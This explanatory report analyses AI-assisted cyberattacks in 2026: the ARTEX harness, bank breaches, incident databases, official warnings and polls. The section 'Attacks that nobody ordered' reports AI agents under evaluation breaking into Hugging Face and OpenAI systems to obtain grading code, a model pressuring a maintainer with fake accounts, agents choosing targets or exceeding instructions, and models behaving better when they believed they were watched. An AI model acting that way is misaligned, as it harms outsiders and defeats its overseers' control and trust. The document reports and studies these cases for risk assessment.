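In August 2026, a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a harness for penetration testing that was behind most of the headlines that autumn. A user describes a goal in words, and ARTEX turns it into commands for AI agents to run. It works with almost any model. On 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals and states were using it against many industries, and that in some intrusions the attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the developer denied responsibility for the crimes and removed the tool from the internet, but that copies and a commercial version were still in use.

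The FBI gave three hours for "some" intrusions, presumably among the quickest, while Fagerland gave 23 hours as a typical time for a different set of targets. ARTEX is therefore not necessarily eight times as fast as Cairn.

The best-documented ARTEX attacks hit South Korean banks. The breaches took place between late September and early October, according to Yonhap's *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), and the targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. The attacks exposed customers' personal data and card details and caused some outages, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays a report by BleepingComputer.

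The American security company CrowdStrike carried out the investigation and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). As in the Cairn case, the attacker was careless, and CrowdStrike found open folders containing ARTEX settings and Claude Code session histories. The targets in these records matched banks that the press had already named. This is strong evidence that the attacker used AI agents against the banks, but it is less clear how much the agents did by themselves.

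It is also unclear whether Claude was involved. News reports linked the attacks to "Claude Code", but Claude Code is a harness that can also run other companies' models. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a cheap Chinese model, and that the attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in some of the Claude Code sessions. Bot Mutiny points out that the report does not identify the model used in the rest. It is similarly unclear whether Claude was involved in the website campaign, which appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. This matters for prevention because Anthropic can cut off someone who uses Claude, but not someone who runs DeepSeek in a copy of Claude Code.

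In Yu and colleagues' trial, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash working alone never got past the outer part of the network, but an attacker using mainly this model stole data from large banks. The attacker may have guided the model, as some participants in the trial did, or ARTEX may be a better harness for attacks. The attacker may also have tried many systems until they got into one. If any of these is true, a model's score in a single test is a poor guide to what a determined person can do with it.

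CrowdStrike found personal details in the records that pointed to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, but news reports differed in how confidently they identified this person as the suspect. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) says the suspect "was likely" this person, while AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) says the suspect "may be" this person. Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link.

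If one young person with ordinary skills broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, AI has given amateurs abilities they did not have before, but if the attacker was an experienced professional, AI may only have saved time.

Companies have linked ARTEX to several other campaigns. CrowdStrike described one in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), and Greig summarises findings by Microsoft and Amazon.

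| Target | Investigator | Attackers | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | CrowdStrike | Unidentified Chinese speaker | Stole customer data |
| "High-value targets" | CrowdStrike | VAPOR PANDA, an espionage group | Spied, with ARTEX, DeepSeek and another model |
| ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software | Microsoft, via Greig | Chinese state-backed group | Carried out a supply-chain attack, which uses a supplier to reach its customers |
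| Accounts for using AI models | Amazon, via Greig | Groups linked to China | Stole access keys and used them to pay for further thefts |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Amazon, via Greig | Groups linked to China | Tried to get past identity checks with live deepfakes |

Stolen access keys could weaken one of the few natural limits on autonomous attacks, the price of tokens. An attacker using stolen AI keys can keep adding agents at almost no cost until the keys' owners notice. Some criminals may therefore pay less than the $50 per breach in the website campaign.

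Investigators agree that ARTEX makes attacks faster, but they differ on how easy those attacks are to detect. According to the FBI, the tool makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, but it works too quickly for defenders to keep up. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Amazon executives think attackers can blend in, even though the tools leave recognisable traces. Both could be true, since attackers may set off alarms while they look for a way in and be harder to spot once they use a real employee's password.

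The claim that anyone can use ARTEX has less evidence. The FBI warned that people with "minimal technical expertise" could run complex operations with it. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian went further, saying in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that even a grandmother without a laptop could use it. But someone who can start an attack may not be able to complete it. No published case involves an attacker confirmed to be a beginner, and several of the groups in the table were professionals before ARTEX existed.

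### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the remaining two incidents, the attacker was an AI system undergoing a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that most seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation rather than to steal the answers.

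AI agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. According to the company, as quoted in *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026), five agents ran commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

While defending itself against an attack, Hugging Face asked a closed model for help, but the model refused because of its safeguards. The company then turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). Safeguards that stop criminals from using a model for attacks can therefore also hinder victims, who have to examine the same malicious code.

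The second incident took place the same month, during an AISI test with internet access turned on and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

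AISI then reran the scenario with variations. Telling the model that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm does not seem to explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being observed.

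Both tests made an attack more likely than it would be in ordinary use. The agents were already working on hacking tasks, and in AISI's test the safeguards that normally block such work were off. An AI assistant that drafts office letters has much less occasion to break into anything. But developers and governments frequently run this kind of test with their most capable models.

No human attacker was involved in these two cases, so there is no need to guess how much of the work AI did. The Hugging Face incident is also evidence about capability. Unlike in AISI's simulated networks, nobody had planted a route for the agents to find.

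### Misuse and unordered attacks

The two groups of incidents are evidence of different dangers. In the espionage, website and bank campaigns, AI did what people asked it to do to help them break in. The risk of such misuse depends on how many people have bad intentions, which models they can get, and how much the models help them. In the July tests, the systems attacked outsiders even though the people in charge did not want them to. That risk would exist even without criminals, and it depends on how developers train their models and how well they contain them.

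A measure that keeps criminals from using a model may not prevent the model from attacking unasked, and vice versa. If a developer gives a new model only to trusted customers, criminals have to wait for an equivalent, but the developer's own agents may still break out of a test. A model that followed its instructions exactly would never attack an outsider unasked, but it would also carry out a criminal's instructions. To guard against both dangers, a developer needs a model that refuses harmful instructions and doesn't go beyond harmless ones.

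The two dangers also scale differently. A criminal group can run as many agents as its money or stolen keys allow. In an attack no one ordered, the number depends on how many agents a developer is already running, which can be large from the start, as it was with the 700 agents at Hugging Face. But developers have an advantage over the police, because they own the computers and can switch the agents off once they notice.

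One case falls near the line between attackers using AI and AI systems attacking on their own. On 30 July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, published an analysis of a campaign in which the operator sent an agent a single instruction and left it alone. According to the University of Texas' *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent decided that its first targets were too few and too hard to exploit. It compared other kinds of software and chose a more promising one to attack, without asking the operator.

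This was misuse, because the operator wanted break-ins and the agent was trying to carry them out. But the agent chose the targets. An operator who asks for "something profitable" may get an attack on a hospital they would have avoided, if only to stay out of trouble with the police. As criminals give broader instructions, agents will make more of these choices, and it will be harder to say whether a particular attack was something the operator asked for.

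### What case reports can establish

One good case report can prove that something is possible. Since October 2026, it has been clear that AI agents can break into real companies' websites without step-by-step help. Fagerland's evidence would support that even if half of the breaches on the panels turned out to be false. But a case report can't show how common such attacks are, because it leaves out attacks that nobody discovered.

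The attacks that are discovered are also unusual. Fagerland found his because the operators had left their panels open, and CrowdStrike found its case because the attacker had left folders open. Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the group used Claude, whose traffic Anthropic can monitor. Careful attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines would avoid detection by all three methods.

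A hypothetical example shows how badly this can skew the published record. Suppose 1,000 careful groups and 40 careless ones use AI agents, and investigators find and report on 1% of the careful groups (ten) and half of the careless ones (20). Careless groups then account for two-thirds of the published cases but only 4% of all the groups. Fagerland recognised this problem in his own data. He saw no obvious sign of state-sponsored hackers on the panels, but assumed they would know how to secure theirs.

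Investigators who read an attacker's records can tell what the AI did but often not what the victim lost, while victims know more about their losses and less about the attacker. For example, the AI coding platform OpenCode reported in October 2026 that attackers had got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. The public evidence that an AI agent was responsible consists mainly of statements by the company, whose founder described non-stop attacks over 48 hours. The European Commission's confirmation of an AI-assisted attack in November 2026 is stronger evidence than a rumour, but a victim's confirmation alone can't establish how much of the work AI did, which usually requires the attacker's own files.

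Many news stories can also make one investigation look like several. Claims Journal, AsiaOne, Yonhap, Stanciuc and Bot Mutiny all covered the same CrowdStrike findings on the Korean banks, so their agreement adds little to the evidence. Reuters did more in the website case by examining the panels itself, identifying the victims and asking them for comment.

Most of the investigators have a commercial interest in what they report. CrowdStrike and NorForge sell security, and fear of a new kind of attacker helps their sales. Reporting that criminals used its product is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also advertises the product as able to do the work of a team of hackers. Anthropic ended its account by recommending that security teams use AI for defence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that governments may need to restrict open-weight models, which compete with Claude,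 with cyberattacks as one of the main reasons.

These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false. Details that go against the publisher's interest deserve more trust, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude invented some of its results, or AISI's account of how one of its own tests went wrong. Victims have the opposite bias, because they want customers to believe that a hacked website was unimportant. SharkNinja's description of its site fits that interest, though it may well be accurate.

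Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations, was fairly calm about ARTEX. He told ABC News that AI tools had not come up with new types of vulnerability and were doing what human hackers do, only faster and against more targets. "We know how to defend against this stuff," he said. That is reassuring for organisations that have those defences in place, though CrowdStrike sells them and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

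## Counting attacks: incident databases, official warnings and losses

Case reports can show that AI agents break into real companies, but judging the threat level requires totals. One public database lists 79 attacks between January and mid-November 2026 in which AI did some of the attacking itself, compared with 13 in 2025 and none in 2024. Government agencies also reported more AI-assisted attacks that autumn, but used words such as "marked" and "numerous" that give little idea of scale. How far total harm has risen is less clear. Serious attacks in Britain more than doubled before AI agents were doing much of the hacking. The clearest jump that coincides with the spread of agents is in Japanese breach reports from October 2026.

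### A database of published attacks

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built *AI Hacking Incidents* in autumn 2026 to find out how much attackers use AI. It includes an attack if a model provider, a security firm, a government or the press has publicly reported that the attackers used AI, or has published credible grounds to suspect it. Each entry covers one operation, however many victims it had. A failed attempt in 2024 to imitate the voice of Ferrari's chief executive therefore counts as much as a campaign against a hundred companies.

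Miessler grades each entry by how good the evidence of AI use is:

- Confirmed (146 entries): the model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as the provider's records or the attackers' instructions to the model.
- Strong (110): a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that looks as if a language model wrote it.
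- Suspected (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or comes from the attacker.

An incident can be labelled "confirmed" without a check by a second party. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers. Even if all 57 are confirmed, the other 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents (61%) have at most one.

| Year | Incidents | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work | Share with AI attack work |
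|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |

The category "AI did attack work" covers semi-autonomous attacks (67 since 2023) and attacks that AI ran on its own (25). Nobody had publicly reported a fully autonomous attack by February 2026, so either most of the 25 came later or Miessler uses a looser standard.

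### Why the count can rise without more attacks

The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = attacks that use AI × share that someone recognises as such × share of those that someone publishes

The database's count of attacks run by AI could have risen from 13 in 2025 to 79 in 2026 without any change in the threat. For example, if there were 1,000 such attacks in each year, recording 1.3% of them in the first year and 7.9% in the second would produce those counts.

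Both shares probably did rise, but investigators also learned what to look for, as Fagerland did from Gambit's work on Cairn. A single announcement can produce several entries. Five of the 27 incidents from 2024 involve state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and all five are dated to February, when OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed them together. Miessler assembled the database over a few weeks in late 2026, when minor incidents from 2023 were harder to find than recent ones.

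The database also covers much more than break-ins. All five entries for 2023 and at least ten of the 27 for 2024 involve deepfakes, which are AI imitations of a real person's face or voice. One entry for 2025 is a romance scam that used fake pictures of Brad Pitt. These crimes do real damage, but counting them doesn't help us judge whether AI can get through the tile wholesaler's gateway. The column for AI attack work is more useful for that than the total.

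The rise in that column is also harder to explain by attention alone. Between 2025 and 2026, assisted cases rose 1.5-fold and cases with AI attack work rose sixfold. Even if greater attention caused the whole rise in assisted cases and affected both kinds equally, cases with AI attack work still rose about fourfold. Attention may well have shifted towards agents, since a criminal asking a chatbot to fix a script was hardly newsworthy by late 2026. But attention would have had to grow four times as much for agents as for other uses of AI to explain the whole difference. Some of the growth is therefore probably real, though the database can't show how much.

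Delays in publication, by contrast, make recent counts too low. Anthropic took about two months to disclose the 2025 espionage campaign. Some attacks from October and November 2026 will therefore enter the database only in 2027, and the figure for 2026 will rise.

It also matters whether we count campaigns or victims. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CrowdStrike had documented "several" incidents that year in which agents made decisions and ran commands. CrowdStrike described four groups of attackers, and even the two with the simpler harnesses had broken into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on such campaigns was the token budget. If so, a group with more money can add victims without adding a campaign, and a count of campaigns will miss the increase.

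### What governments have reported

Agencies that respond to attacks see cases that never reach the press. The UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) reports a "marked rise" in cases since September. That phrase doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from five to 20 or from 500 to 2,000.

The agency's earlier caution makes the statement more credible, since an agency that only wanted to alarm people could have announced a rise sooner. On 3 November, Martin quotes its chief executive, Richard Horne, as warning only of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Horne's warning covered all incidents and the later post covered AI-assisted ones, so the two are not directly comparable.

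The NCSC did not think the attacks were novel, since the weaknesses were old and, as Martin reports, a typical attacker could already get the tools. It had expected this in an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, which predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, and that most groups outside the top state actors would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Attackers can still reach many new victims with existing methods.

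In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" as of November at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. "Agentic offensive frameworks" are harnesses built for attacking, such as ARTEX and Cairn. Like the NCSC, CISA found that attackers' methods had not changed, but it said the harnesses let them target more organisations and try more ways into each.

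A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the AI attacks had affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). Greig also lists departments with recent cyber incidents, including Defense, Treasury and Justice, but the list doesn't establish that AI played a part in each incident.

On 5 December the FBI followed with a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). In it, the FBI described campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, and called ARTEX one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI did not name the targeted agencies, announce any arrests or identify the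 culprits.

Both American documents use "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, including the language models that run ARTEX, though researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. Skinner explains that an executive order by President Trump directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A reader who sees only the title of the FBI's warning could easily think that criminals had obtained a new kind of machine. The change also makes official warnings harder to count, because a search for "AI" will miss some of them.

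Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, all describing familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agencies read one another's work. CISA's alert, to which Canada's cyber agency contributed, refers readers to the FBI's and the NCSC's. But CISA had also responded to incidents itself, so it was not just repeating what others had seen.

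CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, reported attacks on banks and payment companies. It also disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation had exceeded their instructions and accessed systems without permission, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). A national total for "AI attacks" could therefore mix crimes with testing accidents, even though the two call for different remedies.

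### Counting copies of ARTEX

Researchers can also count attack tools. People who run ARTEX control it through a web page, or console, on their own server. Every version shows the same small icon in the browser tab, so researchers could find the consoles in records of regular internet scans. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) relays a count of every exposed console between 1 June and 24 November, with a link to the security firm Intezer.

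The researchers found 8,427 consoles, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October. An English translation of the code went online the same day. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

These figures show that the withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX, but they don't show that it caused the surge. The other 831 consoles appeared before 8 October. Fewer than ten a week appeared in August, or about 45 at most, so nearly all the rest must date from September and the first week of October, at an average of around 150 a week. ARTEX was already spreading fast, and news of the attacks on South Korean banks would have drawn more people to it whatever the developer did.

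The number of users is well below 8,427, because the researchers counted internet addresses, and a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. There is less double counting in the figure of about 4,200 consoles online in the final week, since the median console stayed reachable for eight days. If every operator changed address that often, each would appear at about two addresses in a week, which still leaves more than 2,000 consoles. But the scan misses consoles that careful operators have hidden.

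Many of the consoles also belong to researchers and to red teams, who attack systems with the owner's permission. The Hacker News does not give their share. If these groups ran half of the addresses in the final week, 2,100 would be left for everyone else, but only 210 would be left if they ran 95%.

Most attack tools may never be used in crimes. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) describes a second database, which covers 154 open-source attack harnesses. Published reports link 14 of them to real attacks and seven to confirmed breaches. The census is therefore good evidence that many people obtained ARTEX in a few weeks, but weak evidence of how many used it to commit crimes.

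### Totals that do not depend on recognising AI

One of the main weaknesses of Miessler's database is that someone has to work out whether AI was involved in each attack. Counts of all serious attacks avoid this problem, but they still depend on victims noticing the attacks and reporting them.

Britain's NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The agency put 18 cases in the second-highest category, for attacks that could seriously affect essential services, almost 50% more than the year before. Requests for its support stayed level, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks*. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in all, and if the total was about the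 same a year earlier, the nationally significant share rose from about a fifth to nearly half.

AI agents can't explain much of this rise. Britain had 115 more nationally significant attacks than in the previous year, while Miessler's database has 13 cases of AI attack work worldwide in all of 2025. Some attackers probably used AI without anyone noticing, and chatbots may have helped others write messages or code. But the year covered by the British count ended before Anthropic noticed the first largely AI-run espionage campaign. Serious harm can evidently double for other reasons, so a similar increase in 2026 would not by itself prove that AI was responsible.

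RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026. Horne linked about 75% of them to states. This count isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 204, because it covers incidents of any severity in one part of the economy, while the 204 were serious attacks on any target.

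The Japanese figures fit the timing of the AI attacks much better. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven, a roughly eightfold rise. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes reported breaches by unauthorised access whether or not AI was involved.

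Two of the autumn's best-known causes of alarm explain little of the rise in Japan. The php2shell flaws became public on 20 October, after the 16 days had ended. The website campaign that Fagerland watched targeted Japan, but it had little more than 100 apparent victims across four countries, so it could account for only a small part of the 830 reports.

The reports may still overstate the number of separate attacks. If one attacker breaks into a company that stores data for 300 shops, each shop may have to file a report. A few breaches of that kind could distort the count over a period as short as sixteen days. The eightfold rise in reports is large enough that attacks likely increased, but not necessarily eightfold.

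### Money, speed and outages

The Indian attacks caused direct losses. Attackers altered business records or approval relationships so that the victims' payment systems sent the money. CERT-In did not disclose the total, but The Hacker News reports that another Indian agency described the unauthorised transactions as "multi-crore". A crore is ten million rupees, or roughly $100,000, so the losses were probably at least several hundred thousand dollars. Losses of that size would be serious for a small lender but minor for a national banking system.

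Ransom payments and insurance claims reflect losses even when nobody recognises that AI was involved, but both can be misleading over a few months. If the number of ransomware attacks doubles and the share of victims who pay halves, total payments stay the same. Insurance claims come only from companies with a policy, and large claims can take months to settle.

The time victims take to detect an attack is harder to interpret, because AI changes how long the attack itself lasts. In one campaign against Indian companies, CERT-In found that agents had cut the time between getting in and doing the damage from days to a few hours. Suppose a gang used to spend ten days inside the wholesaler's network before scrambling the files and leaving its note, and an agent now does the same in three hours. The wholesaler finds out after three hours instead of ten days, which looks like better detection,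 although it lost the same files and had less time to stop the attack.

Outages are easy to notice, but also easy to mistake for attacks. In the weeks before the FBI's December warning, widespread failures hit Microsoft platforms and systems at several federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture did report a cybersecurity incident. Counting outages would have made the threat look much worse than it was. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some AI-assisted attacks in Britain caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for later use. A foothold does no visible harm until someone uses it, so some of the damage from the autumn's attacks may not have happened yet.

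Injuries are even harder to attribute. A hospital whose computers are knocked out by an attack may have to delay treatment, but its patients were already ill, so doctors can rarely be sure how much difference the delay made.

### Whether harm has kept pace

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change | Must someone recognise AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with AI attack work, *AI Hacking Incidents* | 13 in 2025 | 79 in 2026, to 17 November | 6-fold | Yes |
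| New ARTEX consoles, The Hacker News | Under 10 a week in August 2026 | 900 to 1,300 a week after 8 October | At least 90-fold | No, but a console is not an attack |
| Japanese breach reports, Nippon.com | Under 7 a day in spring 2026 | 52 a day in early October | About 8-fold | No |
| Nationally significant UK attacks, Security on Screen | 89 in the year to August 2024 | 204 in the year to August 2025 | 2.3-fold | No |
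| UK businesses reporting a breach or attack, DSIT | 43% in the 2025 survey | 43% in the 2025/2026 survey | None | No |

Harm did not rise in step with reported AI use before the autumn of 2026. The biggest British increase came too early to match that use, the share of British businesses that reported an attack did not change, and in late September Martin noted that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. But in October and November, Japanese reports jumped, Indian companies lost money, and the NCSC and CISA were dealing with cases. So harm probably rose that autumn, at least in some countries, but only the Japanese figures give a rate, and they cover 16 days.

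Reported AI use could also grow much faster than harm because agents replace work that people used to do. If a gang that broke into 50 companies a month by hand switched to agents and kept the same pace, the monthly count of AI attacks would rise from zero to 50 with no increase in harm. Some of this has surely happened, since the NCSC found attackers using the same methods on the same weaknesses. But CISA has observed that more organisations are becoming targets, which suggests that agents are also adding attacks.

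On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a campaign that involves all 55 of its field offices and runs until 1 March. One of its aims is faster contact with victims, many of whom now get in touch only after the attack has happened, according to Sanders (2026), in *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*. If the campaign works, the FBI will hear about more attacks, and hear about them sooner, so the winter's figures could rise even if attackers do nothing new.

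## Surveys and experiments: what people fear and why single events weigh so much

In the summer of 2025, three months before Anthropic disclosed the first largely AI-run espionage campaign, 85% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned about cyberattacks using AI. Polls in 2026 also found widespread worry, but the pollsters worded their questions differently, so the results can't show whether concern grew along with the attacks. Specialists worry too, though more about the speed and number of attacks than about new kinds. Psychologists have several explanations for why one incident can frighten people more than a year of statistics, though a strong reaction to a single incident is sometimes reasonable.

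### What pollsters asked the public

The 85% comes from Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*. The polling company asked people how concerned they were about several AI issues, including "Cyberattacks with AI". On that issue, 31.8% chose "extremely concerned", 26.2% "very", 27.2% "somewhat" and 8.6% "not at all". The other 6.2% were unfamiliar with the topic.

The headline figure of 85% combines the first three answers. Verasight offered no option such as "not very concerned", so someone slightly worried had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". The 85% therefore probably includes people who rarely think about the subject. The 58% who were extremely or very concerned are a better measure of serious worry.

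The closest question from 2026 comes from a poll by ABC, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Of five possible dangers, respondents most often saw a "high risk" of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%). Job losses came second (65%) and human extinction last (33%). The interviews took place from 9 to 13 October, according to WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). They ended a week before php2shell became public and a month before the FBI's warning about ARTEX, so respondents answered before much of that autumn's alarming news.

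Comparing the 73% with Verasight's 85% or with the 58% doesn't show whether concern fell or rose, because one poll measured worry and the other measured beliefs about risk. A person can believe that AI will probably hack a bank and not worry about it.

Other polls asked about related subjects. Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover the safety of personal data, and *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll on privacy. People who expect AI to harm their privacy may be thinking of hackers, but also of companies that collect too much about them.

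| Poll | Interviews | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Concern about cyberattacks with AI | 85% at least somewhat concerned |
| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026 | US adults | Effect of AI on the security of their personal information | 71% less secure, 3% more secure |
| Fox News, via Balara | Published 23 April 2026 | US voters | Effect of AI on privacy | 63% hurts, 13% helps |
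| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Impact of AI on privacy and data security over ten years | 69% negative, 6% positive |
| ABC News | 9 to 13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Risk of AI hacking secure systems | 73% high risk |

Americans also expect attacks from abroad. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report a Gallup survey in which 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, including 43% who thought it very likely. But "attack" could mean drones or propaganda as well as cyberattacks, and the question covered a long period.

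### Questions asked more than once

Pollsters have to repeat a question to show whether concern is rising, and the questions they repeated in 2026 were about AI in general.

In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the share had risen to 55%, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September it was 53%, a drop within the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points. General pessimism grew before the spring of 2026, then levelled off during the months when AI's cyber capability rose fastest.

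Annenberg interviewed people from 17 February to 20 March and again from 16 June to 19 July, before and after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there is no sign of a large increase. Most people took part both times, and among those 1,241 the share fell by 1.4 points, which could also be chance.

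The survey was sensitive enough to detect a change in opinion, since opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between the same two waves. But Annenberg did not ask about cyberattacks in either wave, and it asked about privacy and data security only in the second. A person could have become much more afraid of hackers without changing their view of AI as a whole. The interviews also ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the survey can't measure how people reacted to it.

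While some polls found opinion stable, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found growing concern. The poll, taken from 18 to 21 September, also found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. With a partisan gap this wide, a change in national concern may reflect a change in what one party's politicians are telling their supporters.

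### What a percentage can hide

When most people are already at least somewhat concerned, that share has little room to rise, so a newspaper that reports only that figure can make a large change in feeling look small. Suppose that after a frightening year, everyone in Verasight's survey who gave an opinion moved up one step, from "not at all" to "somewhat", "somewhat" to "very", or "very" to "extremely". The share who were at least somewhat concerned would rise from 85% to 94%, while the share who were extremely concerned would rise from 32% to 58%.

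The form of the question also affects how much concern a poll finds. In late March 2026, 80% of the people in Quinnipiac's telephone poll said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About ten days later, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious" and 23% "scared". The samples and methods differed, but concern is unlikely to have fallen by 33 percentage points in ten days.

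Pollsters also get different answers when they mention a danger than when they wait for people to name it. Pew tested this after the 2008 American presidential election by asking voters which issue had mattered most to them. The economy was chosen by 58% of voters when interviewers read out a list of issues that included it, but named by only 35% when there was no list. AI cyberattacks are much less familiar than the economy, so the difference could well be larger for them. Verasight and ABC both mentioned hacking to everyone they interviewed, so their results show how people respond to the idea, not how often they think of it.

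Rankings of fears also depend on which fears a poll lists. Hacking ranked above job losses in ABC's poll, but TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August 2026 that the main fear was still AI replacing people's jobs.

Finally, people may expect a danger to affect somebody else. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own jobs. Similarly, the owner of the tile wholesaler might tell ABC that the risk of AI hacking is high, but imagine the target as a bank or a power station and not patch the gateway.

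### What specialists expect

The World Economic Forum surveys business leaders and security officials every year. According to its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), it collected the latest responses between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept 804 of 873 after checking respondents' qualifications. Of those 804 respondents, 316 (39%) were chief information security officers, according to BusinessGhana's *Cyber Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*.

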